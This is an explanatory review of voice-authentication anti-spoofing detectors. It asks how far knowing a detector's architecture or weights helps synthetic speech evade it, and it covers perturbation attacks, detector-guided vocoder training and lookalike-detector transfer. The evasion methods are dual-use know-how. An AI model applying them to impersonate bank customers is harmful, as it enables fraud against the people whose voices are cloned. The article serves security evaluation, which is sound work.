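# Does exposing an anti-spoofing detector's architecture let synthetic speech evade it?

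## How does a voice-login system reject synthetic speech?

Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Banks use it to check callers, and phones and voice assistants use it to recognise their owners. Because software can now imitate a particular person from a few seconds of recording, these systems also need a classifier, called a countermeasure or detector, that separates real human speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech. The detector's design may be public or may leak. Yuan and Duan reported in 2019 that a detector with a hidden structure caught synthetic speech almost every time, while detectors with a known structure often let it through. Judging that result requires knowing what a detector does with a recording and how researchers count its mistakes.

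### Why the verifier needs a second check

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into training, enrolment and recognition. In training, a network learns from many speakers to turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. At enrolment, the customer supplies a few samples, and the system stores their embedding as a reference. At recognition, the system computes an embedding of the caller's speech, measures its similarity to the reference, and accepts the claimed identity if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Some systems ask for a passphrase, while others run in the background of an ordinary conversation.

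An attacker can play back a recording of the customer, which is called replay. Voice conversion regenerates the attacker's own speech in the customer's voice, keeping the same words, while text-to-speech (TTS) software generates the customer's voice from written text. Replay is the simplest method, but Wu, De Leon and colleagues (2016) point out in *Anti-Spoofing for Text-Independent Speaker Verification* that it cannot produce the specific sentences needed in a live call-centre conversation.

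The verifier offers little protection because it measures resemblance to the customer, which these methods are designed to produce. Wu and colleagues cite an early experiment with 283 speakers in which TTS raised the share of false identity claims accepted by one verifier from 0.28% to 86%, and by another from 0% to 81%. The synthetic speech was poor by modern standards. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) attributes its success partly to the close similarity between the statistical models behind the synthesiser and the verifier.

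Verifiers have since changed a great deal, but designers still put most of their anti-spoofing effort into the detector. ASVspoof 5 is the latest in a series of public challenges on spoofed speech, and one of its two tasks is to build a complete system that resists both impostors and synthetic voices. The leading entries listed in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) each combined one or two verifiers with three to twelve detectors. A system can run verification and detection in sequence, so that a caller has to pass both, or merge their scores into one.

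### What synthesis leaves in the sound

A text-to-speech (TTS) system first prepares the text, for instance by writing out "£1.99" in words. An acoustic model then predicts a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. Many of the newest systems follow the same order but use a string of discrete audio codes instead of a spectrogram, and the decoder of an audio codec instead of a vocoder.

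A good vocoder can rebuild sound from the spectrogram of a natural recording so well that ordinary listeners hear no difference. In a TTS system, however, the vocoder works from a spectrogram predicted by the acoustic model, which is never quite like a natural one. King concludes that all synthetic waveforms contain tell-tale artefacts, audible or not. Current detectors essentially work by finding these artefacts.

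### One utterance, from sound to decision

If a caller speaks for four seconds and the system records 16,000 samples a second, the detector receives 64,000 numbers. A classical front end cuts them into short overlapping windows. In Wu and colleagues' settings, each window lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one begins every 5, which gives about 800 windows. For each window, the front end measures the strength of different frequencies and condenses the result into a few cepstral coefficients, numbers that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Designers choose features that might expose flaws in synthetic speech. Wu and colleagues derived one set from the signal's phase (roughly, how its component waves line up in time) because most synthesisers of the period handled phase in a simplified way.

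A classifier then reduces all of this to a single number, the score. By convention, a higher score means the speech is more likely to be real. The system rejects the call if the score falls below a threshold and otherwise accepts the verifier's decision.

The layout of features and layers is the detector's architecture, and the numbers it has learned in training are its weights; an attacker may know one without the other. Five kinds of detector recur in the research:

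- A Gaussian mixture model on cepstral features describes real and synthetic speech each as a blend of bell curves, and scores a clip by which blend fits it better.
- A light convolutional network is a compact image-style network that scans a spectrogram, or a similar table of features, for local patterns.
- RawNet2 takes the sound wave directly and learns its own features from it.
- AASIST builds on RawNet2's feature extractor and adds a graph network, which relates evidence from different frequencies to evidence from different moments.
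- Detectors built on self-supervised speech models start from a large network, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, that has already learned the regularities of natural speech from huge collections of recordings. Designers add a small classifier and usually retrain the whole on examples of spoofed speech.

A trained detector may rely on cues that have little to do with the voice. King reports that nearly all the detectors in the 2021 ASVspoof challenge relied on artefacts in the parts of recordings without speech, and in the 2017 data some recordings contained perfect digital silence, which made the task trivial in places.

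Most detectors are trained on the ASVspoof datasets, which have accompanied the ASVspoof challenges since 2015. The 2019 edition, the first to include neural synthesisers, has a logical-access part (TTS and voice conversion) and a physical-access part (replay). Its speech comes from about 100 people recorded in studio conditions. The evaluation portion of the logical-access part contains 13 attack systems, numbered A07 to A19. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses them to test whether a detector works on unfamiliar synthesis. ASVspoof 5 is far larger, with almost 2,000 speakers recorded on their own microphones in their own rooms. Its main evaluation set holds 138,688 real clips and 542,086 spoofed clips from 16 attacks, seven of which include processing designed to mislead a detector, a verifier or both.

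### Counting the mistakes

Raising the score a clip needs to pass makes a detector accept fewer synthetic clips but reject more real ones. The table below illustrates this with invented counts for 100 real and 100 synthetic clips, each scored between 0 and 1. The last column shows the same synthetic clips after an attacker has altered them to raise their scores.

| Threshold | Real clips rejected | Synthetic clips accepted | Altered synthetic clips accepted |
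|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of synthetic speech that the system accepts at a threshold fixed in advance. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 6% for the ordinary clips. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic speech accepted equals the share of real speech rejected. Here that threshold is also 0.5, so the EER is 6% too.

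After the attack, the two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.7, so a researcher who recomputes the EER will report 15%. But the bank set its threshold at 0.5 before the attack existed, and at 0.5 the detector accepts 40 of the 100 altered clips. Recomputing the EER means choosing a new threshold using labels that show which clips are fake. A deployed system doesn't have those labels, so it can perform much worse than its EER suggests.

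An EER of 50% means the detector does no better than chance. If its scores are unrelated to whether the speech is real, a threshold that rejects 30% of the real clips will also reject about 30% of the synthetic ones and accept the other 70%. The two error rates are equal only when the threshold rejects half of each group.

When the EER is above 50%, synthetic clips tend to score higher than real ones. This happens even without an attacker. Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, measured an EER of 57.86% for AASIST2, a relative of AASIST, on speech from recent synthesisers. Reversing all its decisions would have lowered the EER to about 42%. An attacker can produce the same effect by raising the scores of synthetic clips until most of them outrank real speech. Reversing the decisions would not solve the problem in that case, because ordinary synthetic speech would still score low and would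 therefore be accepted.

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 dropped the EER as their main measure because thresholds have to be set beforehand and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Their new measure adds the share of spoofed clips accepted to 1.90 times the share of real clips rejected. Wang and colleagues calculated this measure twice for each entry, once at the best threshold in hindsight and once at a threshold fixed in advance. Among teams free to use outside data, the entry with the best result in hindsight would have accepted every clip at the fixed threshold. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but the fixed threshold was meant for another scale and was about −0.64. A one-line conversion of the scores fixed most of the problem. This kind of fault is easy to fix because the operator can find it by testing with known recordings, but those tests can't reveal a shift in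 scores caused by a new attack.

Studies of attacks often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If the aim is only to pass the detector and every attempt counts, this is the false acceptance rate on the attack clips, which is 40% in the example. Some researchers count only the clips that the detector rejected before the attack. If the six clips that passed before the attack still pass, that rate is 34 out of 94, or 36%. If the aim is to log in, a clip must pass the verifier too. If 80 of the 100 altered clips pass the verifier, between 20 and 40 pass both, depending on the overlap. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which attempts were counted and whether success meant passing the detector alone or the verifier too.

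### How well detectors do now

Synthetic-speech detectors perform very well on familiar benchmarks. Four of the five leading ASVspoof 5 entries that could use outside data had EERs between 3.3% and 4.4% on a sample of the challenge's evaluation clips. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 3.60% on the full set and 0.03% on another dataset, SpoofCeleb. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own commercial detector, reports 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 and cites an academic leaderboard on which four other commercial systems score between 0.38% and 0.79%. The challenge restricted entrants' training data, so the commercial systems' lower error rates may be due as much to data as to better design.

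Error rates vary widely between synthesisers. The 3.60% in the wavelet study combines results ranging from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on the hardest, a publicly released voice-cloning system. Speech quality is a poor guide to which attacks will be hard to detect. When teams could train only on the challenge's own data, the hardest attack was MaryTTS, an old-fashioned system that joins pieces of recorded speech, while two modern voice cloners were among the easiest to catch. When teams used large pre-trained speech models, MaryTTS became one of the easy attacks. Difficulty seems to depend on how far the synthesiser's flaws differ from those in the detector's training data.

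Detectors have struggled with unseen synthesisers since the first ASVspoof challenge in 2015, when they caught familiar attacks almost perfectly but did very badly on one TTS system that was missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues asked four of the leading ASVspoof 5 teams to run their systems, unchanged, on samples from five other datasets, and 19 of the 20 resulting EERs were above 10%. On the 2019 logical-access data, whose synthesisers were several years older than those in ASVspoof 5, the EERs ranged from 16% to 27%. The organisers also trained one detector on every combination of three ASVspoof training sets and tested it on a wider range of material. On Codecfake, a dataset built around neural audio codecs, its EER never fell below 21%.

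The starkest recent figures come from Sharma and Wang, who ran eight publicly available models, without retraining, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent synthesisers. The best model had an EER of 28.98%, and four had EERs of 47% or higher. On one of the voice-conversion systems, no model got below 41%. The synthesisers may not account for all of this error. The real speech came from recordings unlike those in most of the training sets, one of the models was a speaker verifier used as a detector, and most of the synthetic clips had undergone compression, added noise or similar processing that the real clips had not. This processing can lower a detector's EER as well as raise it. White noise lowered the best model's EER from 26.7% to about 18%, perhaps because the noise itself marked a clip as synthetic. Still, 26.7% on the unprocessed clips is far above the figures on ASVspoof 5.

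*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a detector, AASIST on top of a self-supervised model, that had an EER of 0.83% when the training and test clips came from the same group of synthesisers. The paper does not treat this figure as a measure of practical security, because a real attacker can choose from many synthesisers, including ones absent from the detector's training data.

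An attacker may therefore get past a detector without knowing anything about its internals, by using a synthesiser that was missing from its training data. To show that exposing a detector causes harm, researchers have to compare attacks with and without the exposed information using the same synthesiser. Otherwise, they may attribute to the exposure evasions that an unfamiliar synthesiser would have achieved anyway.

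## What does it mean for a detector to be exposed?

A detector is exposed if the attacker knows some part of its internals, such as the architecture, the weights or the training data, and confidential if the attacker knows none of them. An attacker may still be able to test a confidential detector, for example by phoning a bank to find out whether a recording gets through. The harm an exposed part can do depends on what the attacker has to achieve and on how the audio reaches the system.

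### What the attacker has to get past

*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) sets out a demanding version of the task, in which a recording must pass all four checks. The detector has to score it as real, the verifier has to match it to the customer, and a speech recogniser has to find the requested words in it. Finally, a person who reviews a suspicious or disputed transaction has to believe that the customer is speaking.

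These aims can conflict, because a change that hides the traces of synthesis may also make the voice harder to recognise. Attackers therefore often minimise a weighted sum, which Kamel and colleagues write as L_auth + λL_spoof. The first term is large when the recording is far from passing the verifier, the second is large when it is far from passing the detector, and λ sets the balance between them. *MixedTruth* (2026), a study of detectors for recordings that mix real and synthetic sound, gave attackers complete knowledge of two detectors. The attackers could change a detector's decision much more easily when they did not also have to preserve the words, the speaker's identity and the sound quality. A success rate measured against the detector alone can therefore overstate the danger to a login system. Many early results have this limitation. Das, Tian and colleagues knew of no research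 on optimised attacks against a verifier and a detector together when they reviewed the field in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020).

The audio can reach the system in three ways. With digital injection, the attacker feeds a sound file directly into an app or a server, so the detector receives exactly the samples that the attacker computed. Sending the audio over a phone line encodes and distorts it. Playing it through a loudspeaker adds room acoustics and microphone flaws. Kamel and colleagues conclude that finely tuned alterations often fail when played aloud, even if the attacker had full access to the model.

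*Spoofing and anti-spoofing*, a 2015 tutorial by Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, separates direct attacks, which happen before the sound becomes digital data, from indirect attacks by intruders inside the system. This distinction is less clear for banking apps because the caller's own phone makes the recording, so an attacker can submit digital audio without breaking into the bank or touching the customer's phone.

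### The parts an attacker may know

A simple detector might compute its score as *ax* + *by* + *c*, where *x* and *y* are two measurements of the sound. Its architecture is the choice of measurements and the rule for combining them, and its weights are *a*, *b* and *c*. An attacker who knows only the architecture knows that the score depends on *x*, but not whether raising *x* raises or lowers it. An attacker who also has the training data can fit values for *a*, *b* and *c* that are probably close to the real ones. An attacker who sees scores can submit three suitable clips and solve for the three unknowns, while accept/reject answers reveal much less per clip. With the weights, an attacker can calculate the effect of any change directly, so if *a* is 2, raising *x* by one unit adds 2 to the score.

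Real detectors are far more complicated. One light convolutional network trained for *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) has 10 million weights, and the effect of changing one sound sample on the score depends on the rest of the clip. Nobody could recover those weights from a few scores. But an attacker who has them can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the score.

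| What the attacker has | What it allows in principle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Try synthesisers that the detector may not have met in training, or build a lookalike detector from public material and hope for transfer |
| Accept/reject answers | Keep the clips that pass, search for the boundary between acceptance and rejection, and label examples for training a lookalike |
| Scores | See whether each small change helped, and so estimate the gradient by trial and error |
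| Training data | Train a lookalike on the same examples, which may lead it to rely on the same cues, and see which synthesisers are missing |
| Architecture | Build a lookalike with the same layout, and find out which properties of the sound the detector ignores |
| Weights, together with the architecture | Run an exact private copy, compute its gradient and test clips without limit or risk of discovery |

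An attacker may have several of these at once, and some are of little use alone. Weights without the architecture are a list of numbers with no instructions for using them. An attacker who has the architecture but not the training data starts with an untrained network and has to train it on whatever examples they can find.

Knowledge of a single part can also be incomplete. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker on four scales: knowledge of the features, knowledge of the learning algorithm, knowledge of the training examples, and "leverage", meaning which features the attacker can change. They give the example of a commercial malware detector with a public architecture, private training data and a mixture of known and undisclosed features. They note that security companies tend to hide features rather than algorithms. In speech,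 Kassis and Hengartner's attacker has no access to the speakers and utterances that trained the target, but can use the same synthesis methods that produced its fake examples. In their tests, using the same methods made the attacker no stronger.

An attacker in the table's first row can still try to evade the detector. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which concerns detectors of synthetic singing, assumes an attacker who never sees the target's architecture, weights, scores or decisions. This attacker optimises the audio against lookalike detectors, then submits it to the target without further changes.

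### What "white-box" and "black-box" have meant

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box, but they disagree about what the terms mean. Yuan and Duan (2019), in *Spoofing Speaker Verification Systems with Deep Multi-speaker Text-to-speech Synthesis*, called a detector white-box when its "model structure" was revealed to the TTS system. In the same month, Liu and colleagues used the term for an attacker who knows the detector's internals. Their method needs the trained weights, which it holds fixed while computing how to change the input. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in the Google study *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, distinguish a white-box attacker with full access, a black-box attacker who can submit clips and observe the results, and an "agnostic" attacker who cannot query the detector.

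The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. If the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, NIST places the attack in an intermediate category, gray-box. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, makes much the same distinction. Yuan and Duan use "whitebox" to describe revealing the structure alone, which would be gray-box by either definition. A reader who takes the term in its stricter sense could easily conclude that knowing the architecture is enough for attacks that require the weights.

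"Black-box" is used just as inconsistently. In the Google experiment, the black-box attacker sees the detector's confidence that a clip is fake. Kamel and colleagues would call that grey-box, because they reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only accept/reject decisions. For Das and colleagues, a black-box attacker may see either scores or decisions, while a grey-box attacker knows the features but not the statistical models.

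A test can also be called black-box when the attacker's material has much in common with the target. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) used the term for a test of their synthesiser on an AASIST detector that was not used in the attack. But AASIST had been trained on the same collection of 251,154 recordings as the detectors that were used, and the synthetic half came from an earlier version of the same synthesiser. Someone attacking a bank would rarely have a substitute so closely related to the bank's detector. Success in this test shows that the attack can transfer to another architecture, but not whether it would still work if the training data also differed.

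### Altering a recording or retraining the synthesiser

Developers design ordinary synthetic speech to sound natural and resemble a particular person, not to evade detectors. Das and colleagues call attacks with such speech non-proactive. Attackers who target a detector can either alter finished recordings or change the synthesiser that makes them.

In the first approach, the attacker takes a synthetic clip that the detector would reject and adds a calculated disturbance, which must be small enough to preserve the voice and avoid suspicion. The attacker usually has to repeat the calculation for each clip. Both studies by Liu and colleagues work this way. The 2019 study altered the spectral features that the detector analyses and then rebuilt a sound wave from them. Kassis and Hengartner argue that this conversion weakens the disturbance and leaves machine-like artefacts that detectors can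 pick up, so they compute the disturbance directly on the sound wave.

In the second approach, the attacker uses a detector's outputs when training the synthesiser. Cui and colleagues, for example, adjust a vocoder until a chosen detector tends to classify its output as genuine, while the original training objective keeps the speech natural. This training takes a lot of computation but happens only once. Afterwards, the vocoder produces new sentences at its usual speed, without the detector or any extra processing.

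The second attacker has more leverage, in Suciu and colleagues' terms. A disturbance can only slightly change a finished clip, but a synthesiser can generate the whole clip differently, as long as it still sounds like the customer. The two approaches may also benefit differently from the same leak, so a result for one does not necessarily hold for the other.

### How designs become known

Most of the documented exposure comes from publication. Teams in the ASVspoof challenges describe their systems in papers, and others rebuild them. In 2019, Liu and colleagues found complete descriptions of only a few top-ranking entries. Their copy of one design performed about as well as the original, and their reduced version of another had a lower error rate than the best single model its inventors had reported. Google's researchers later trained four open-source detectors from scratch on public data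 and came close to the published error rates. Outsiders can therefore reproduce a published design and its accuracy, but these results don't establish whether a copy makes the same mistakes as the original, which matters more to an attacker.

Some developers release the weights too. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a paper on impersonating speakers, checks its output with a detector whose trained weights anyone can download. That detector extracts features with a pre-trained speech model and was trained on the public ASVspoof 2019 data, so an attacker could know its architecture, weights and training data.

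Public pre-trained models partly expose the detectors built on them. If a company builds its detector on a public speech model and leaves that model unchanged, as in the designs examined in *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), most of the detector's weights may already be public. Only the small classifier on top is secret. If the company retrains the whole network, its weights will differ from the public ones, but an attacker who guesses which model it started from still has a good basis for building a similar detector. An outsider may not know whether a particular bank's detector uses a public model, or which one.

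A detector may also be exposed through software on a customer's device, because the device's owner can examine the program. Security researchers have studied this risk for classifiers that filter other kinds of malicious content, but there appears to be no public case of someone extracting a voice-spoofing detector from a phone or smart speaker. Extraction from the device would not be possible in the banking scenario that Kassis and Hengartner describe, because verification and detection both run on the bank's server and the app only sends the recording.

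An employee or an intruder could copy the detector from that server. Kamel and colleagues list insiders among the ways an attacker could have full access, but again there seems to be no documented theft of a voice detector. Das and colleagues object that someone who already has full access to a system may have no need to forge speech. That is true of an intruder who can change the bank's decisions or approve a transfer, but it is less convincing for a contractor who can read the model files without being able to alter the running system, or for a former employee who kept a copy.

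Finally, an attacker can learn about a detector by using it. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, a case study from outside speech, Šrndić and Laskov observe that significant information about a deployed classifier is available from various sources. For speech detectors, the Google experiment shows that access to scores can be enough to guide an attack, but its detectors ran in a laboratory. A caller to a bank usually gets less information. If the call fails, the cause could be the detector, the verifier or an unrelated fraud check, and repeated failures may lead the bank to lock the account. There seems to be no public account of anyone reconstructing a bank's detector this way.

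The documented cases therefore involve research detectors that their makers chose to publish. They show what outsiders can do with a known design, but not how often commercial designs leak.

### What an exposed speaker verifier gives away

The verifier may also leak, with different consequences. In *V2S attack* (V2S is short for "verification-to-synthesis"), Nakamura, Saito and colleagues (2019) asked whether someone who obtained a verifier could use it to recreate the voices of its enrolled users.

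The researchers' verifier was a neural network that assigned speech to one of 260 Japanese speakers. To imitate one of these speakers, the researchers trained a voice converter with two objectives. The verifier had to attribute the converted speech to the target, and a speech recogniser had to detect the same sounds before and after conversion. Without the second objective, the converter could have produced noises that the verifier accepted but that no longer carried the words. The researchers did not train the converter on recordings of the target.

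Listeners compared V2S speech with speech from a conventional converter trained on a few of the target's own recordings. For conversions from one man's voice to another's, 61% of judgements rated the V2S speech more natural when the conventional converter had five recordings. On resemblance to the target, 53% favoured the conventional converter, a difference that could be due to chance. With 30 recordings, 67.5% favoured the conventional converter on resemblance. For conversions from a man's voice to a woman's, the conventional converter's speech resembled the target more closely even with five recordings.

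Access to the exposed verifier therefore helped the attacker about as much as five recordings of the customer would have, at best. Even this may be an overestimate, because the researchers took the average and spread of the target's pitch from real recordings, which the imagined attacker would not have. The verifier had also been trained on the four targets' speech, and its network had a dedicated output for each of them. In a system that stores a separate embedding for each customer, an attacker would probably need the stored embedding as well as the network. The listening tests did not show whether the converted speech would pass a detector.

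Nakamura and colleagues describe their verifier as "white-boxed", meaning that the attacker knows its architecture and the target's label. But the training procedure also requires the verifier's weights, because it sends errors back through the trained network. Those weights hold the information about the customer's voice, since an untrained network with the same architecture would contain nothing about anyone. A detector's weights, by contrast, record general differences between real and synthetic speech. Leaking them may help an attacker disguise a cloned voice, but it does not give the attacker the customer's voice to clone.

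### Measuring the effect of disclosure

To find out how much a leak matters, a researcher needs two attackers who differ only in what they know. The effect of disclosure is the difference between their success rates:

effect of disclosure = false acceptance rate of the informed attacker − false acceptance rate of the uninformed attacker

Suppose 10% of an uninformed attacker's clips pass the detector, 14% pass when the attacker knows the architecture, and 60% pass when the attacker also has the weights. Disclosing the architecture then adds 4 percentage points, and disclosing the weights adds another 46. Disclosing the architecture might add more if the attacker already has the training data and can use it to train a close copy of the detector. A claim about a leak's effect should therefore specify what the attacker knew beforehand.

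Both attackers have to face the same trained detector at the same threshold. If the researcher changes the detector between the two conditions, as Yuan and Duan did, any difference in results may come from the detectors. Comparing EERs also fails this requirement, because each EER has its own threshold.

The informed and uninformed attackers must also use the same synthesiser, target voices, sentences and channel, and put in the same effort. If the informed attacker gets a week of computing and the uninformed attacker gets an hour, the experiment partly measures computing time. Both must also meet the same standard of success, preferably that the clip passes the verifier and still sounds like the customer. Because any single detector may have weaknesses of its own, the researcher should repeat the comparison with several architectures and several training runs of each.

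The hardest condition to meet is letting the uninformed attacker optimise too. An attacker without access to the target could still optimise against a lookalike built from public designs and data. Cui and colleagues control most of the other factors well. Their detectors stay fixed, and their test sets contain the same real recordings and differ only in the vocoder that produced the synthetic ones. But their baseline vocoder had no detector-guided training. Comparing it with a vocoder tuned against the target therefore measures the total gain from optimising against a detector, including whatever the attacker could have gained from a lookalike. Isolating the effect of disclosure requires comparing a vocoder tuned against the target with one tuned, with equal effort, against a lookalike.

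## How can a speech synthesiser learn from a detector's design?

An attacker who knows only a detector's architecture can build a network with the same layout and train it to tell real speech from a synthesiser's output. The attacker can then use that network's scores to improve the synthesiser. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Speech researchers adopted GANs to make synthetic voices sound better, not to defeat voice logins.

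### Two networks in one training loop

A GAN consists of a generator, here the synthesiser or one stage of it, and a discriminator, which tells real samples from generated ones. Training alternates between the two. The first step adjusts only the discriminator's weights, so that it gives real speech a probability near 1 of being real and generated speech a probability near 0. The second step adjusts only the generator's weights, so that its output gets a higher probability. The training software calculates this second adjustment by tracing the discriminator's gradient back through the output to the generator's weights. The discriminator is a detector of synthetic speech, although it usually learns from the output of only one synthesiser.

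Most speech systems combine this with a more traditional objective:

synthesiser's loss = reconstruction loss + weight × adversarial loss

The reconstruction loss measures how far the output is from a real recording of the same sentence. Minimising it keeps the words and the voice right, but tends to produce muffled speech when no other loss is used. Suppose some feature of a sound has the value 1 in half of the real recordings and 3 in the other half, and the text can't be used to predict which. A synthesiser that always predicts 2 has the lowest average squared error, even though no real recording has that value. Speech researchers call this averaging over-smoothing.

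A discriminator would quickly learn to recognise a voice full of 2s. The adversarial loss penalises output that the discriminator recognises as synthetic. It is commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the speech is real. The loss is about 2.3 at *p* = 0.1 and about 0.1 at *p* = 0.9. On its own, this term would also reward realistic speech with the wrong words. The weight on the adversarial loss sets its balance with the other term, and a weight of zero gives conventional training.

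### From anti-spoofing to better sound

In *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis Incorporating Generative Adversarial Networks*, Saito, Takamichi and Saruwatari (2017) used this objective to reduce over-smoothing. They point out that their discriminator can be regarded as an anti-spoofing classifier, so ideas from spoofing detection can be used in synthesis. Their work extended an earlier method that, according to Das and colleagues, added a weighted loss from an anti-spoofing system when training a synthesiser.

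The experiment was small, with 450 training sentences from one male Japanese speaker and 53 test sentences. The acoustic model predicted a spectral frame for every 5 milliseconds of speech. The discriminator, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, used 25 cepstral coefficients to judge each frame separately. In the main test, pitch and timing came from real recordings, so the researchers changed only the spectrum. They first trained the acoustic model conventionally, then used its output to start training the discriminator, and finally alternated between training the two networks.

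Saito and colleagues measured evasion by calculating a spoofing rate, the share of synthetic speech parameters that a discriminator classed as natural. The rate rose steeply as the adversarial weight increased from 0 to 0.2, and exceeded 99% at a weight of 0.3. Reconstruction loss got worse over the same range, meaning that the synthetic speech matched its target recordings less closely while becoming harder for the discriminator to distinguish from real speech in general.

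The 99% is much weaker evidence about voice logins than it seems. The discriminator behind it was trained on real speech and the conventional synthesiser's output, but not on the new synthesiser's output. A detector retrained on that new output might have caught it. The discriminator also evaluated each frame in isolation, whereas a deployed detector can combine evidence from a whole call.

Das and colleagues classify the method as a white-box attack on a detector. The researchers had the architecture and weights of the discriminator that guided the training, but they calculated the spoofing rate with a separately trained discriminator. The result is therefore closer to transfer between two detectors with similar training data than to an attack on a detector whose weights the attacker has.

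The improvement in sound was clearer. In listening tests with 22 to 24 people each, listeners preferred the adversarially trained speech to conventionally trained speech at both weights tested. The method also improved voice conversion, where listeners heard better quality and a closer resemblance to the target speaker. Of six GAN variants, the Wasserstein GAN, which Yuan and Duan later used in their attack, got the highest ratings.

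Two of the less successful tests by Saito and colleagues show more about what a synthesiser can learn from a detector. When they applied the method to the lengths of speech sounds, the spread of lengths moved closer to that of real speech, but listeners heard no significant difference. A discriminator given only these lengths was less accurate than one given spectrum and pitch, and the researchers infer that it was therefore less useful for training the synthesiser. In the other test, the discriminator used features from spoofing detection that describe the spectrum's shape and how it changes from frame to frame. These features separate real from synthetic speech well, but listeners much preferred the speech produced by training with the plain features. Removing the cues that a detector uses therefore does not necessarily remove the flaws that people hear.

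### Ordinary vocoders already train against discriminators

Adversarial training has since become routine in vocoders. *HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020), an influential example, trains a vocoder against two groups of discriminators. One group examines the sound wave at three levels of smoothing. The other contains five networks that each examine samples spaced at a fixed interval, such as every second or every third, to find faults in the voice's repeating patterns. Besides the adversarial and reconstruction losses, training includes a feature-matching loss, which compares a real clip with its synthetic counterpart inside the discriminators and penalises differences at every layer. This gives the vocoder far more guidance than a final score would.

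Listeners rated the largest version 4.36 out of 5 for quality, against 4.45 for real recordings. When Kong and colleagues trained a smaller version without the five interval-based networks, quality fell substantially, and it fell less when they removed the other group instead. This is fairly direct evidence that a discriminator's architecture affects which flaws a vocoder learns to avoid.

In *Is GAN Necessary for Mel-Spectrogram-based Neural Vocoder?*, Du, Ai and colleagues (2025) called GAN-based vocoders the most popular and widely used kind. When they retrained five vocoders without discriminators, an automatic measure of quality fell for all five, from 3.93 to 3.71 for HiFi-GAN. A sixth did not train properly. Their explanation is that the usual reconstruction loss compares spectrograms, which contain no phase information, so the vocoder has to learn phase from the discriminators. Early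 spoofing detectors also examined phase, so training for quality may remove some of the evidence they relied on.

Discriminators are not essential, however. Du and colleagues designed a vocoder that predicts phase explicitly and needs no adversarial training, and listeners rated it 4.12, compared with 4.14 for a leading GAN-based vocoder. But new adversarially trained designs are still appearing, including *PhaseGAN* (2026) and *SCNet* (2026).

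Ordinary synthesis can therefore be hard to separate from an attack, since a developer who has never heard of speaker verification may release a vocoder that trained for weeks against a kind of detector. Detectors still catch much of this speech because they can learn from the flaws that remain when vocoder training ends. *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022) used neural vocoders to make training data by extracting acoustic features from real recordings and rebuilding the sound from them. A detector trained with the rebuilt clips as its fake examples performed well against full TTS and voice-conversion systems. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a related detector, based on RawNet2, that learned to identify both whether a clip was fake and which vocoder had produced it. According to the survey, newer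 synthesisers built on diffusion models or audio codes leave weaker traces of this sort.

In an experiment on disclosure, the uninformed attacker's synthesiser should therefore have had adversarial training too, since anyone can use that method.

### Why a lookalike can stand in for the real detector

An attacker who has the architecture but not the weights has to hope that a substitute detector will push the speech in roughly the direction that fools the real one. An invented example shows how close that direction has to be.

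Suppose a detector computes its score from two measurements of the sound, *x* and *y*, and accepts any clip that scores above 0. Its weight vector is (2, 0), with length 2, so raising *x* by one unit adds 2 to the score and changing *y* has no effect. A synthetic clip scores −1. The attacker can move the clip a total distance of 1 in *x* and *y* before it sounds worse.

An attacker who has the weights puts the whole shift into *x*, which raises the score by 2 to +1. An attacker without them follows the weight vector of another detector, the lookalike. The cosine of the angle between the two detectors' weight vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is 0.6, the attacker raises *x* by 0.6 and *y* by 0.8. The change in *y* doesn't affect the score, but the change in *x* raises it by 1.2 to +0.2, so the clip still passes.

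| What guides the shift | Cosine | Change in score | Final score | Shift needed to reach 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own weights | 1 | +2 | +1 | 0.5 |
| A lookalike | 0.6 | +1.2 | +0.2 | 0.83 |
| An unrelated detector | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 5 |

The break-even cosine here is 0.5. If a lookalike built from another public design already gave the attacker 0.55, learning the real architecture would not change the outcome for this clip. If that lookalike gave only 0.4, and one built from the real architecture gave 0.6, the leak would get the clip accepted instead of rejected.

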